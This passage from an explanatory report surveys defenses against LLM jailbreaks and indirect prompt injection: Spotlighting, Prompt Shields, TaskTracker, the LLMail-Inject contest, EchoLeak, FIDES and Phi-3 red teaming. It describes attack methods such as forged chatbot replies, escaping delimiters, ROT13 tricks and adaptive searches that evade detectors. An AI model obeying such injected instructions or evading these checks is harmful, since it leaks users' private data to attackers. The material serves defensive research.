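Blocking prefill doesn't stop the Context Compliance Attack, however, because that attack ends with an ordinary message from the user. The forged reply comes earlier in the conversation, where these rules still allow it.

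Small websites may be more exposed than the large providers. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites and found that eight, used on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. They tested the attack on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites, and adding a forged chatbot reply to the history raised that to 55%. After they reported the flaw, the plugin's makers fixed it. The second most popular plugin began logging a warning but stayed vulnerable.

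### Later tests

There is very little direct evidence on whether Skeleton Key still works. Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt* reports one success in five attempts on Llama 3.2 and two in five on DeepSeek-R1, but five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate for either model.

Broader tests suggest that such a simple attack would now have little success against the best-defended models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Skeleton Key, as Microsoft described it in 2024, would easily have qualified. The testers found none for the Claude and GPT models they tried in August 2026, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but found some for two other models. Franco's red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 included persuasive requests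 sent once, without feedback, which resemble Skeleton Key's appeal to trained researchers. These requests worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 3.0% on Opus 4.8, but 7.6% on the newer Fable 5.1.

These improvements don't come automatically as models become more capable. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, though for some the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credits the gains to developers' work on their defenses.

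## Spotlighting and detectors for indirect prompt injection

Developers defending against indirect prompt injection know in advance which text to distrust, because their application fetches the emails, documents and web pages. Microsoft's Spotlighting alters this untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Two detectors, Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, flag any hidden instructions they find.

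### Three ways to mark a document

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed three forms of spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Suppose an email contains only the sentence "Lunch is at noon."

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< Lunch is at noon. >>` |
| Datamarking | `Lunch^is^at^noon.` |
| Encoding | `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=` |

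Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, datamarking puts one between all the words, and encoding rewrites the whole text, here in Base64. In each case the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the altered text. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

Delimiters are the weakest form of spotlighting because an attacker who learns the symbols can type the closing one inside the email and continue as if the document had ended. Hines and colleagues include delimiters only for comparison and advise against using them. Datamarking is harder to imitate because the marks run through the whole text, but an attack written without spaces would carry no marks. The researchers suggest placing the marks at random positions and choosing a new marker for every request. A five-character marker drawn from a set of 30 characters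 has about 24 million possible values, so seeing an old marker would help an attacker very little.

Encoding can also fail if the defense uses ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so an attacker could write the instructions in ROT13 and the defense would turn them back into plain English. The researchers recommend a method such as Base64, which they say an attacker can't exploit in this way.

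### The first test results

To measure the effect, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing a version of a simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They used three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so a proper summary that mentioned the odd instruction counted as a failed attack.

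Without a defense, the attack worked 50% to 60% of the time when GPT-3.5 Turbo was summarizing. A warning in the system prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. The other two forms did far better:

| Form and model | Success rate, summaries | Success rate, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Datamarking, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Datamarking, text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
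| Datamarking, GPT-4 | not given | 1.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack success rate fell from above 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding achieved that, but Hines and colleagues advise against using it with that model because the model made mistakes in decoding and its scores on ordinary language tests dropped sharply. The decoding mistakes may have helped the defense, since a model that can't make out a document can't follow the instructions in it. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests. Datamarking did not measurably lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four tests, which included classifying film reviews and answering questions about a passage. The researchers therefore recommend datamarking as a minimum and encoding for the most capable models.

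All 1,000 documents contained variations on one attack, so the test covered much less than its size suggests. In another experiment, the researchers added examples of injections to the system prompt, along with the right responses, and the attack success rate fell below 5%. They distrusted this result because the examples and the test documents both reflected the attacks they already knew.

Microsoft's researchers also had no clear explanation of why Spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, offers one. Google's version inserted a marker every eight characters, and it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If Microsoft's version works the same way, Spotlighting helps more by making the commands in a text harder to recognize than by telling the model where the text came from. Google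 expected the defense to be weaker in some languages.

Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a flaw in early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as people's voices. Engineers moved the signals to other frequencies, which prevented accidental interference. But "phone phreaks" imitated the tones to make free calls, until the telephone companies gave the signals a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions. The researchers think Spotlighting resembles the change of frequencies, which helped but did not stop deliberate interference.

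### Prompt Shields

Microsoft launched Prompt Shields in March 2024, the month the Spotlighting paper appeared. It is a classifier that Microsoft trained on known attacks in several languages and continues to update. One part checks the user's messages for jailbreaks, and the other checks documents for hidden instructions (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*).

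Attacks are harder to detect in documents than in user prompts. "Find my important emails and forward them to this address" is an ordinary request from a user but an attack in somebody else's email, so the classifier has to determine whether a command is out of place. Customers can set Prompt Shields to block such text or only label it. Microsoft gives no error rates in the product's documentation.

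Microsoft announced Spotlighting as an option within Prompt Shields at its Build conference in 2025. The option, which is still in preview and off by default, encodes documents in Base64. Encoded documents use more tokens, which raises the cost and can push a long document over the size limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding to users who didn't ask about it. In its announcement of the preview, Microsoft cites the fall in attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, but not the later tests.

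### TaskTracker

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, chose not to define what a malicious instruction looks like. Their detector, TaskTracker, instead measures how a model reacts to a text. It uses the model's activations, the internal lists of numbers that circuit breakers also act on. TaskTracker records them once when the model has processed only the user's request, and again when it has processed the request and the document together:

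change = activations(request + document) − activations(request)

A document that is only material to summarize leaves the model's task unchanged, but one that contains a new instruction shifts the model's activations in a recognizable way. A linear classifier can learn to detect this shift. It multiplies each activation value by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

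To train the detector, the researchers took paragraphs from a set of reading questions and inserted unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions. They didn't train on any attacks. They then tested the detector on jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks. They measured its performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned text a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

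TaskTracker scored at least 0.99 on all six open-weight models. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 it scored 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages and computer code, TaskTracker scored 0.934 and Prompt Shields 0.959. TaskTracker reached 0.989 after retraining on similar data. These scores don't measure how many attacks get through once a company sets the threshold strictly enough to avoid false alarms.

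Another experiment gives some evidence that TaskTracker doesn't just detect questions. The researchers wrote clean passages containing a natural question, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is", and poisoned passages that told the model to answer the same question. A detector using the early layers of a small Phi-3 model could barely tell the two apart, scoring about 0.6. With the later layers, it scored around 0.99.

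TaskTracker needs access to a model's activations, which the makers of commercial models don't usually share. A developer can instead run a smaller open-weight model alongside the main one and check the smaller model's activations. The researchers also tried two attacks aimed at TaskTracker. In one, they presented the injected text as a further step in the user's task, and in the other they told the model to lie about its new instructions. Both attacks failed, but the researchers had written them themselves, and they noted that very long injections might produce a weaker signal. They then invited the public to try to evade TaskTracker.

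### A contest against an email assistant

BIPIA, one of the existing benchmarks for indirect injection, came partly from the Spotlighting team. It has about 35,000 test cases, but Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMail-Inject* that these come from only 50 attack templates, combined with different tasks and positions in the text. BIPIA also tests only how a model responds to injected text, not whether the attack can get through a whole system.

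In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, participants wrote an email to the user of a simulated assistant. The email had to reach the model, get past the defense and make the assistant send a specific message to a specific address. On the hardest of the four levels, the assistant searched the mailbox for messages about a budget, and the attacker had to make it send out a profit forecast from one of those messages. Participants could attack two models, Phi-3 medium and GPT-4o mini. Each was protected by Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, a judge model that looked for injections, or all four together.

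Participants knew which defense they faced and how it worked. After each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's reply, the system prompt or the exact markers that Spotlighting used.

The first round, an official competition of the IEEE SaTML security conference, ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). A second round followed in the spring. Altogether, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. In one successful email, the attacker posed as a friend in trouble with the boss, asked for a confirmation message to be sent, and promised pizza and beer in return.

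In the first round, about 3,000 of 371,000 attempts (less than 1%) succeeded completely, but many of the failures came from teams that kept trying until they won. The table shows the share of teams that beat each defense on the hardest level with GPT-4o mini. It also shows the average number of failed attempts before a winning team's first success, across all levels and both models.

| Defense | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success |
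|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Judge model | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | not given |

The judge model was the best single defense, but it requires running a second language model on every email. With spotlighting, almost no attacks worked on Phi-3 when it had many emails to process. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect this was because Phi-3 couldn't handle the marked text, in which case it would also have been a poor assistant.

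Evading a detector also seemed to make an attack less effective. The assistant called its email tool in 19% of the attempts that a detector caught but only 4% of those that no detector caught. The difference exaggerates the effect, however, because the uncaught attempts include harmless messages that participants sent to probe the defenses and every attempt against Spotlighting, which doesn't detect anything.

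For the contest's second round, Microsoft updated Prompt Shields, gave TaskTracker newer models and revised the judge's instructions. It also blocked the first round's attacks and close paraphrases of them. Nobody beat all the defenses together on GPT-4o mini in that round, although a leaderboard lists three successes against the same combination on Phi-3. Microsoft made all these changes at once, so the contest doesn't show which helped most. The second round also had fewer teams and lasted only five weeks.

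### Missed attacks and false alarms

The researchers later ran the detectors on all the attacks that had made the assistant call its tool. They also measured false alarms on 1,000 genuine emails from the energy company Enron. The ranges for Prompt Shields cover its older and newer versions.

| Detector | Caught, first round | Caught, second round | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
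| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Judge model | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The thresholds for the false alarm test may have differed from those used to count caught attacks, so a detector may not achieve both figures with the same threshold. Even so, the table helps explain why a company might sell a classifier that misses a third of attacks. If one email in 10,000 were an attack, the judge, with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag about 500 harmless emails for every attack it caught. Prompt Shields raised no false alarms on the Enron emails, which suggests that its true rate is below about 0.3%. When the researchers treated an email as an attack if any detector flagged it, they caught 99.8% of the first round's attacks, but the false alarm rate on the Enron emails rose to 10%.

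Ordinary business email often contains instructions, such as requests to send a report or forward a message. A classifier that relies on wording will therefore miss some attacks or block some legitimate email. TaskTracker did better on the contest attacks, perhaps because it also takes the user's request into account.

The contest covered only one harmful action, sending an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later public competition with 41 scenarios, in which attackers also targeted agents that write code or operate a computer.

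### The attacker moves second

The strongest criticism of these defenses came in October 2025 from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

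Researchers tested Spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised the success rate above 95%. In this search, a language model proposes many versions of an injection, a program tries each one on the defended system and scores the result, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. In a separate contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

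Attackers often presented their task as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's. Marking the text doesn't help much against this, because the model may correctly identify the text as part of a document and still treat the task as a necessary step.

Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as the use of delimiters, which its inventors advised against, so their result may overstate the weakness of datamarking and encoding. But Microsoft's own contest combined datamarking with random delimiters, and more than half of the teams still beat this defense on the hardest level.

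Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that examine text, though not Prompt Shields or TaskTracker. Their search succeeded 71% of the time against one detector and over 90% of the time against the others. The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who emails a stranger wouldn't get that score, but one with an account on Microsoft's cloud could run drafts through Prompt Shields beforehand and see which ones it flags.

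The study also deliberately ignores how much effort an attack takes, and gives attackers plenty of computing power, because it aims to find out whether a defense can fail. Microsoft's contest is more informative about effort. A winning team needed almost six times as many attempts against the judge model as against Prompt Shields.

### Why fixed sets of attacks flatter a defense

Researchers usually build a test set from attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers know these attacks too, and may train on them or similar ones. The test therefore mostly covers attacks the developers had already considered, while a real attacker looks for ones they overlooked.

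Suppose a filter catches 99% of the ways to phrase a certain instruction. A test with a fixed set of typical phrasings will show an attack success rate of about 1%. But an attacker who tries 300 phrasings at random has a 95% chance of finding one that gets through, and can then send it to thousands of people. An attacker who gets feedback from each attempt will probably need far fewer attempts.

Attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, depend heavily on the kind of test. The rate was 2% with AgentDojo's ready-made attacks and 96% with the search by Nasr and colleagues. It was 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed human-written attacks from Microsoft's contest without adapting them to the model. The contest used a different task, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large spread.

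Newer general-purpose models show a similar gap. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of at most 0.2% on earlier benchmarks for agents, but 22.8% on the contest attacks, even with its reasoning set to high. GPT-5 mini's rate was 47%. The researchers later used GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks modeled on successful ones from the contest. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined these attacks after a failure, so these two rates are closer to a minimum than to the most an attacker could achieve.

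### Whether a better detector would be enough

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested the hope, raised by TaskTracker's results, that activations would be harder to disguise than words. It used a similar detector on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, and the detector caught every ordinary injection at a false alarm rate of 5%. The researchers then used full access to the model to search for a string of text that would lower the detector's score without stopping the attack. With that string added, the detector caught only 48% of injections. The same string hardly affected a separate classifier that examined only the text, which caught 60% instead of 62.5%. Combining different kinds of detector should therefore make evasion harder, although an attacker could search for a string that evades both.

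Abdelnabi, who had led the work on TaskTracker and the contest, argues with Bagdasarian in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that the problem is more fundamental. They borrow a theory of privacy in which the context determines whether it is right to share information. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to an advertiser. An attacker can always invent a context that makes a forbidden action look legitimate, such as a message claiming that the advertiser is the specialist's new office. Rules strict enough to stop this will also make the assistant refuse some genuine requests.

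This argument rules out a perfect defense of this kind, but it doesn't show that attacks must stay easy. To make them harder, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes checking whether each set of tool calls follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite, instead of judging the suspicious text. If someone asks only for a summary, sending an email doesn't follow. With a vaguer request, such as "deal with my messages", it is much more debatable which tool calls follow.

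Microsoft (2025) calls Spotlighting and Prompt Shields "probabilistic" defenses, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail. Researchers had already bypassed Microsoft's injection classifier in January 2025 with an attack called *EchoLeak*. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use several layers of defense.

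Microsoft is still adding detectors. In July 2026, it announced that its email security product, Defender for Office 365, would look for injections before a message reaches the mailbox (Microsoft, 2026). According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the product treats a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines the message automatically. This could stop many crude attacks before any assistant processes them. For attacks that get through, Microsoft relies on limiting what an assistant can do, including through research systems such as FIDES, which controls where untrusted information can go.

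## Limiting what a successful prompt injection can do

If some injections will always get past the detectors, the damage depends on what an assistant can do once an injection succeeds. In 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, showed that an outsider could steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending one email to an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, it might read the email along with internal files and leak the files' contents.

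Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. According to Aim's page on EchoLeak, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. Copilot's default settings left companies exposed, but Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

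GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both organizations rated the attack as easy and the loss of secrecy as serious. Microsoft gave a higher score because it also counted effects beyond Copilot and some ability to alter data.

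The case study *EchoLeak* describes how three kinds of safeguard failed. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the attacker's email because it read like a normal business request. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognize every form of link. A list of approved web addresses should have kept the data from reaching the attacker's server, but one approved address offered a way around it. The filter and the list both followed fixed rules, which guarantee nothing in cases they don't cover.

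Prompt injection can be used to steal data when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An assistant that reads email can't avoid hostile text altogether, so most of the defenses below restrict its access to private data or its ability to send data out.

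### Lowering the odds and ruling things out

In July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public, the Security Response Center grouped its defenses into prevention, detection and impact mitigation. The prevention and detection measures, which include Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, are probabilistic. For impact mitigation, Microsoft also uses deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

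| Measure | What it does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and Spotlighting | Make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions | The model may still obey |
| Prompt Shields | Catches many injections before the model reads them | Some go undetected |
| Permissions and file labels | Keep Copilot from using certain files | Copilot can leak the files it can use |
| Blocked images and links | Close known routes for stealing data | An attacker may find another route |
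| User approval | Stops the action until the user agrees | The user may agree without checking |

Permissions matter because Copilot normally has the same access as the employee using it. A company can label its most sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarizing them, but this makes Copilot less useful for work on those files.

Microsoft began blocking the ways an injection can leak data after Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, reported one that used an image in an answer. The company blocked that one and looked for similar ones, such as certain links. As EchoLeak shows, this approach is difficult because an attacker needs only one way that Microsoft hasn't thought of.

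Some actions can't be safely automated, so the user has to approve them. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. The software enforces this step every time, but people who see many approval requests tend to accept them without reading. Microsoft Research has tried to limit these requests to the few actions that need them.

### Labels that travel with the data

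*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that surrounds the model with ordinary software that tracks where data came from and checks each tool call before it runs. The model still proposes actions but plays no part in the check, so persuading the model that an action is legitimate does not help an attacker get it past the check.

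Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When data from two sources mix, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

The second line means that only someone who could read both sources may read the result. FIDES also keeps a label for the context, which is everything the model has read so far. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context influenced the model's output, so the output gets the label of the whole context.

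A policy then applies two rules to tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows the agent to take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The permitted-flow rule allows it to send data only to people on the data's reader list.

Suppose Nina asks her agent to deal with a new email from a scammer. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the scammer a salary file that only Nina and her colleague Omar may read.

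| Step | Trust label of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| Nina makes her request | Trusted | Everyone |
| The agent reads the email | Untrusted | Nina and the scammer |
| The agent obeys and opens the salary file | Untrusted | Nina |
| The agent tries to send the file to the scammer | FIDES blocks the call | |

The model obeys the injection and opens the file. But the call to send the file breaks both rules, because the context is untrusted and the scammer isn't on the reader list. The developer can have FIDES either refuse the call or ask Nina about it.

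If Nina herself had asked the agent, before it read any email, to send the file to an outside accountant, the context would still have been trusted. A developer can allow a message when either rule holds, on the assumption that Nina meant to share the file. Requiring both would be safer but would block her request.

The reader lists also catch leaks that no attacker planned. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering unread mail. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also emailed him. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the reader list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

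### Keeping untrusted text away from the main model

With these rules alone, one outside email would make the context untrusted and block almost every consequential action after it. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.

If Nina asks the main model to summarize three emails and send the summary to Omar, a second model with no access to tools reads the emails and writes the summary. FIDES puts the summary in another variable, and the main model tells the email tool to send that variable to Omar. An injection in the emails may corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that chooses the recipient.

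This isn't enough when the next step depends on what an email says, such as whether someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. The attacker may still be able to change the answer, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction, so a developer may decide to let the main model act on it. The meeting's details still come from the email, so an attacker could put a fake appointment in Nina's calendar. If the main model has to read the full text, the context becomes untrusted and the strict rules apply again.

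### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. Task completion is averaged across the four settings, and the attack counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected and judged not to be real successes.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
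|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 84% | 72% |
| Unprotected agent plus policy checks | 0 | 42% | 39% |
| FIDES with its checks turned off | 21 | 61% | 52% |
| FIDES | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The paper's headline figure is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. Without an attack, FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. The gap narrowed to 22 points under attack because the injections also kept the unprotected agent from completing some tasks.

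With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the basic agent under the same checks by 16 points instead of 8. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 points of the basic agent when neither had policy checks. But without the checks, nothing stops the main model from opening a variable and following an injection, so this gap measures only the performance lost by using variables, not the full loss from securing the agent.

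The policy is supposed to block many of the lost tasks. In banking, for example, several tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want. The agent's next step depends on this kind of data in about 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names.

The zero in the table means that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers removed them by hand. The cases they removed across all the agents included actions that the policy allows, such as sending a harmless Slack message. The researchers also labeled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, whereas a real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

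Adaptive attackers are less of a threat to FIDES than to a detector. Rewording an injection can get it past a detector but doesn't change the label on the email that contains it. To get past FIDES, an attacker has to find data with the wrong label or a harmful action that the policy permits.

AgentDojo's ready-made attacks have become less useful for this kind of comparison. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested 105 of them, all in the Slack setting, on two other agent designs. Every model resisted all of them even without policy checks, so the test can't show how much the checks help. Both designs separate untrusted text from the model in charge, which may explain part of the result.

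### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

The comparison with an unprotected agent may be unfair to FIDES if real agents constantly stop to ask permission. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore counted how many approvals each design needed. They also built a new agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. These are their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

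| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Basic with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful to companies that would otherwise require approval for every consequential action, because the agent can skip approvals that are unnecessary under the policy. For a company willing to run an agent with no approvals and no policy, adding labels improves security, but the agent completes fewer tasks.

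PRUDENTIA improves on FIDES mainly by telling the model about the labels and rules, so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But vouching for an email also marks any instructions hidden in it as trusted, such as white text on a white background, which the user can't see. The experiments assume that users make these decisions correctly.

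*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, extends the approach to agents that use a web browser. This is harder because one page can mix a shop's own text with customers' reviews and private account details, and a click can do almost anything. In its design, the user lists trusted websites, and the operators of those sites label the parts of each page. The software hides untrusted and private parts from the model until the model requests them.

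The researchers built 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. As a worst case, they also assumed that an attacker could dictate a model's output whenever the model read untrusted text. SPIDES still blocked every attack. Another defense, which asks for approval when data moves between sites, let 53% to 73% of attacks succeed because many attacks stay within one site.

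SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and did better than the unprotected agent on two of the five models. With Opus 5.5, this was partly because hiding passwords and other private material avoided refusals by the provider's safety filters. SPIDES reduced usefulness much less than FIDES did in its first tests, but it needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each completed task, and the researchers again assumed a user who never approves an attack. SPIDES also depends on website operators adding labels that browsers don't currently receive.

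### What the guarantee leaves out

All these systems depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. If a company labels all internal mail as trusted, that label also covers messages from a colleague's hacked account. The guarantee also assumes that the user, the tools and the developer's instructions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks or a tool whose description contains an attack.

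Even with perfect labels, an attacker can mislead the user. A scammer's email might cause the second model to write that a supplier has changed its bank account. FIDES would show Nina this summary, and she might pay the scammer herself, without the agent making a forbidden tool call. An interface could mark the summary as based on outside text, but Nina would still have to decide whether to believe it.

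By default, FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. Those checks alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left through Copilot's answer. To guard against such an attack, a developer has to treat any link the answer might load as a way to send data to outsiders. Microsoft suggests doing this for links to sites that aren't on an approved list.

FIDES also allows some indirect leaks. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may infer something about the secret data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret. Kolluri and colleagues add that policy checks don't protect against a model's own errors. An agent that misunderstands Nina's request can still do the wrong thing even when its context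 is fully trusted.

### What has reached products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its free toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as experimental, and developers have to turn it on. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and sends that text to a second model, which requires an extra model call.

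The toolkit treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the tool that reads email therefore loses the protection without warning. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command window, has an experimental version of the same checks for some of GitHub's tools. The checks address an attack in which a stranger posts a request on a public project and a coding agent responds by publishing private code there. GitHub's server can label material from public projects as untrusted and material from private ones as private. Once an agent has read both, the policy prevents it from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can continue without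 asking.

Most other tools don't supply labels. Microsoft has released a prototype program that adds them, but someone has to write the labeling code for each tool and write or choose a policy. The company also plans to propose a standard way to attach labels in the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools. Neither the Agent Framework release nor the GitHub one covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product EchoLeak affected.

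## The break-fix cycle used to train the Phi models

Besides putting filters, labels and approval steps around a model, Microsoft can correct the model itself when it does the training, as it does for Phi, a family of small open-weight language models. In April 2024 it released the Phi-3 series, with versions of 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest can run on a smartphone, where there may be no content filter to catch harmful answers, so preventing them depends heavily on the model's training.

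Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company taught the Phi-3 models to refuse harmful requests. This training came after the main training run and followed a repeated process that Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle. The AI Red Team attacked a version of the model, the training team turned the failures into new training data, and the red team then attacked the retrained version.

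### One round of the cycle

An invented rule can stand in for the real ones. Suppose the model must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

The training team first collects examples. Microsoft took public datasets about harmful requests, used GPT-4 to write new answers, and added its own data for particular risks. For the invented rule, the data would include questions such as "Who did it?", each with a polite refusal.

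The team then trains the model in two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, each example is a request with a good answer, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. In *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, each example has a better and a worse answer to the same request. The training widens the gap between them, using a frozen copy of the model from before this stage as the starting point:

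loss = −log σ(β × [log *b* − log *w*])

*b* is the better answer's current probability divided by its probability in the frozen copy, and *w* is the same ratio for the worse answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the bracketed term equals log 4, and with β at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41. Training repeatedly adjusts the model in this way over many pairs.

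Both stages train the model on a mix of safety examples and ordinary requests. The team trains several candidate models on different data mixtures, runs automated tests of safety and general quality, and sends the most promising ones to the red team.

In the invented case, the candidate refuses to name the murderer when a tester asks directly. When the tester asks for a bedtime story about the case, the story ends with the murderer's arrest. The training team then writes more requests for bedtime stories and, for supervised fine-tuning, pairs each one with a story that keeps the secret. For DPO, it adds the story that gave the secret away as the worse answer. Microsoft used its own new data in whichever of these two forms worked better.

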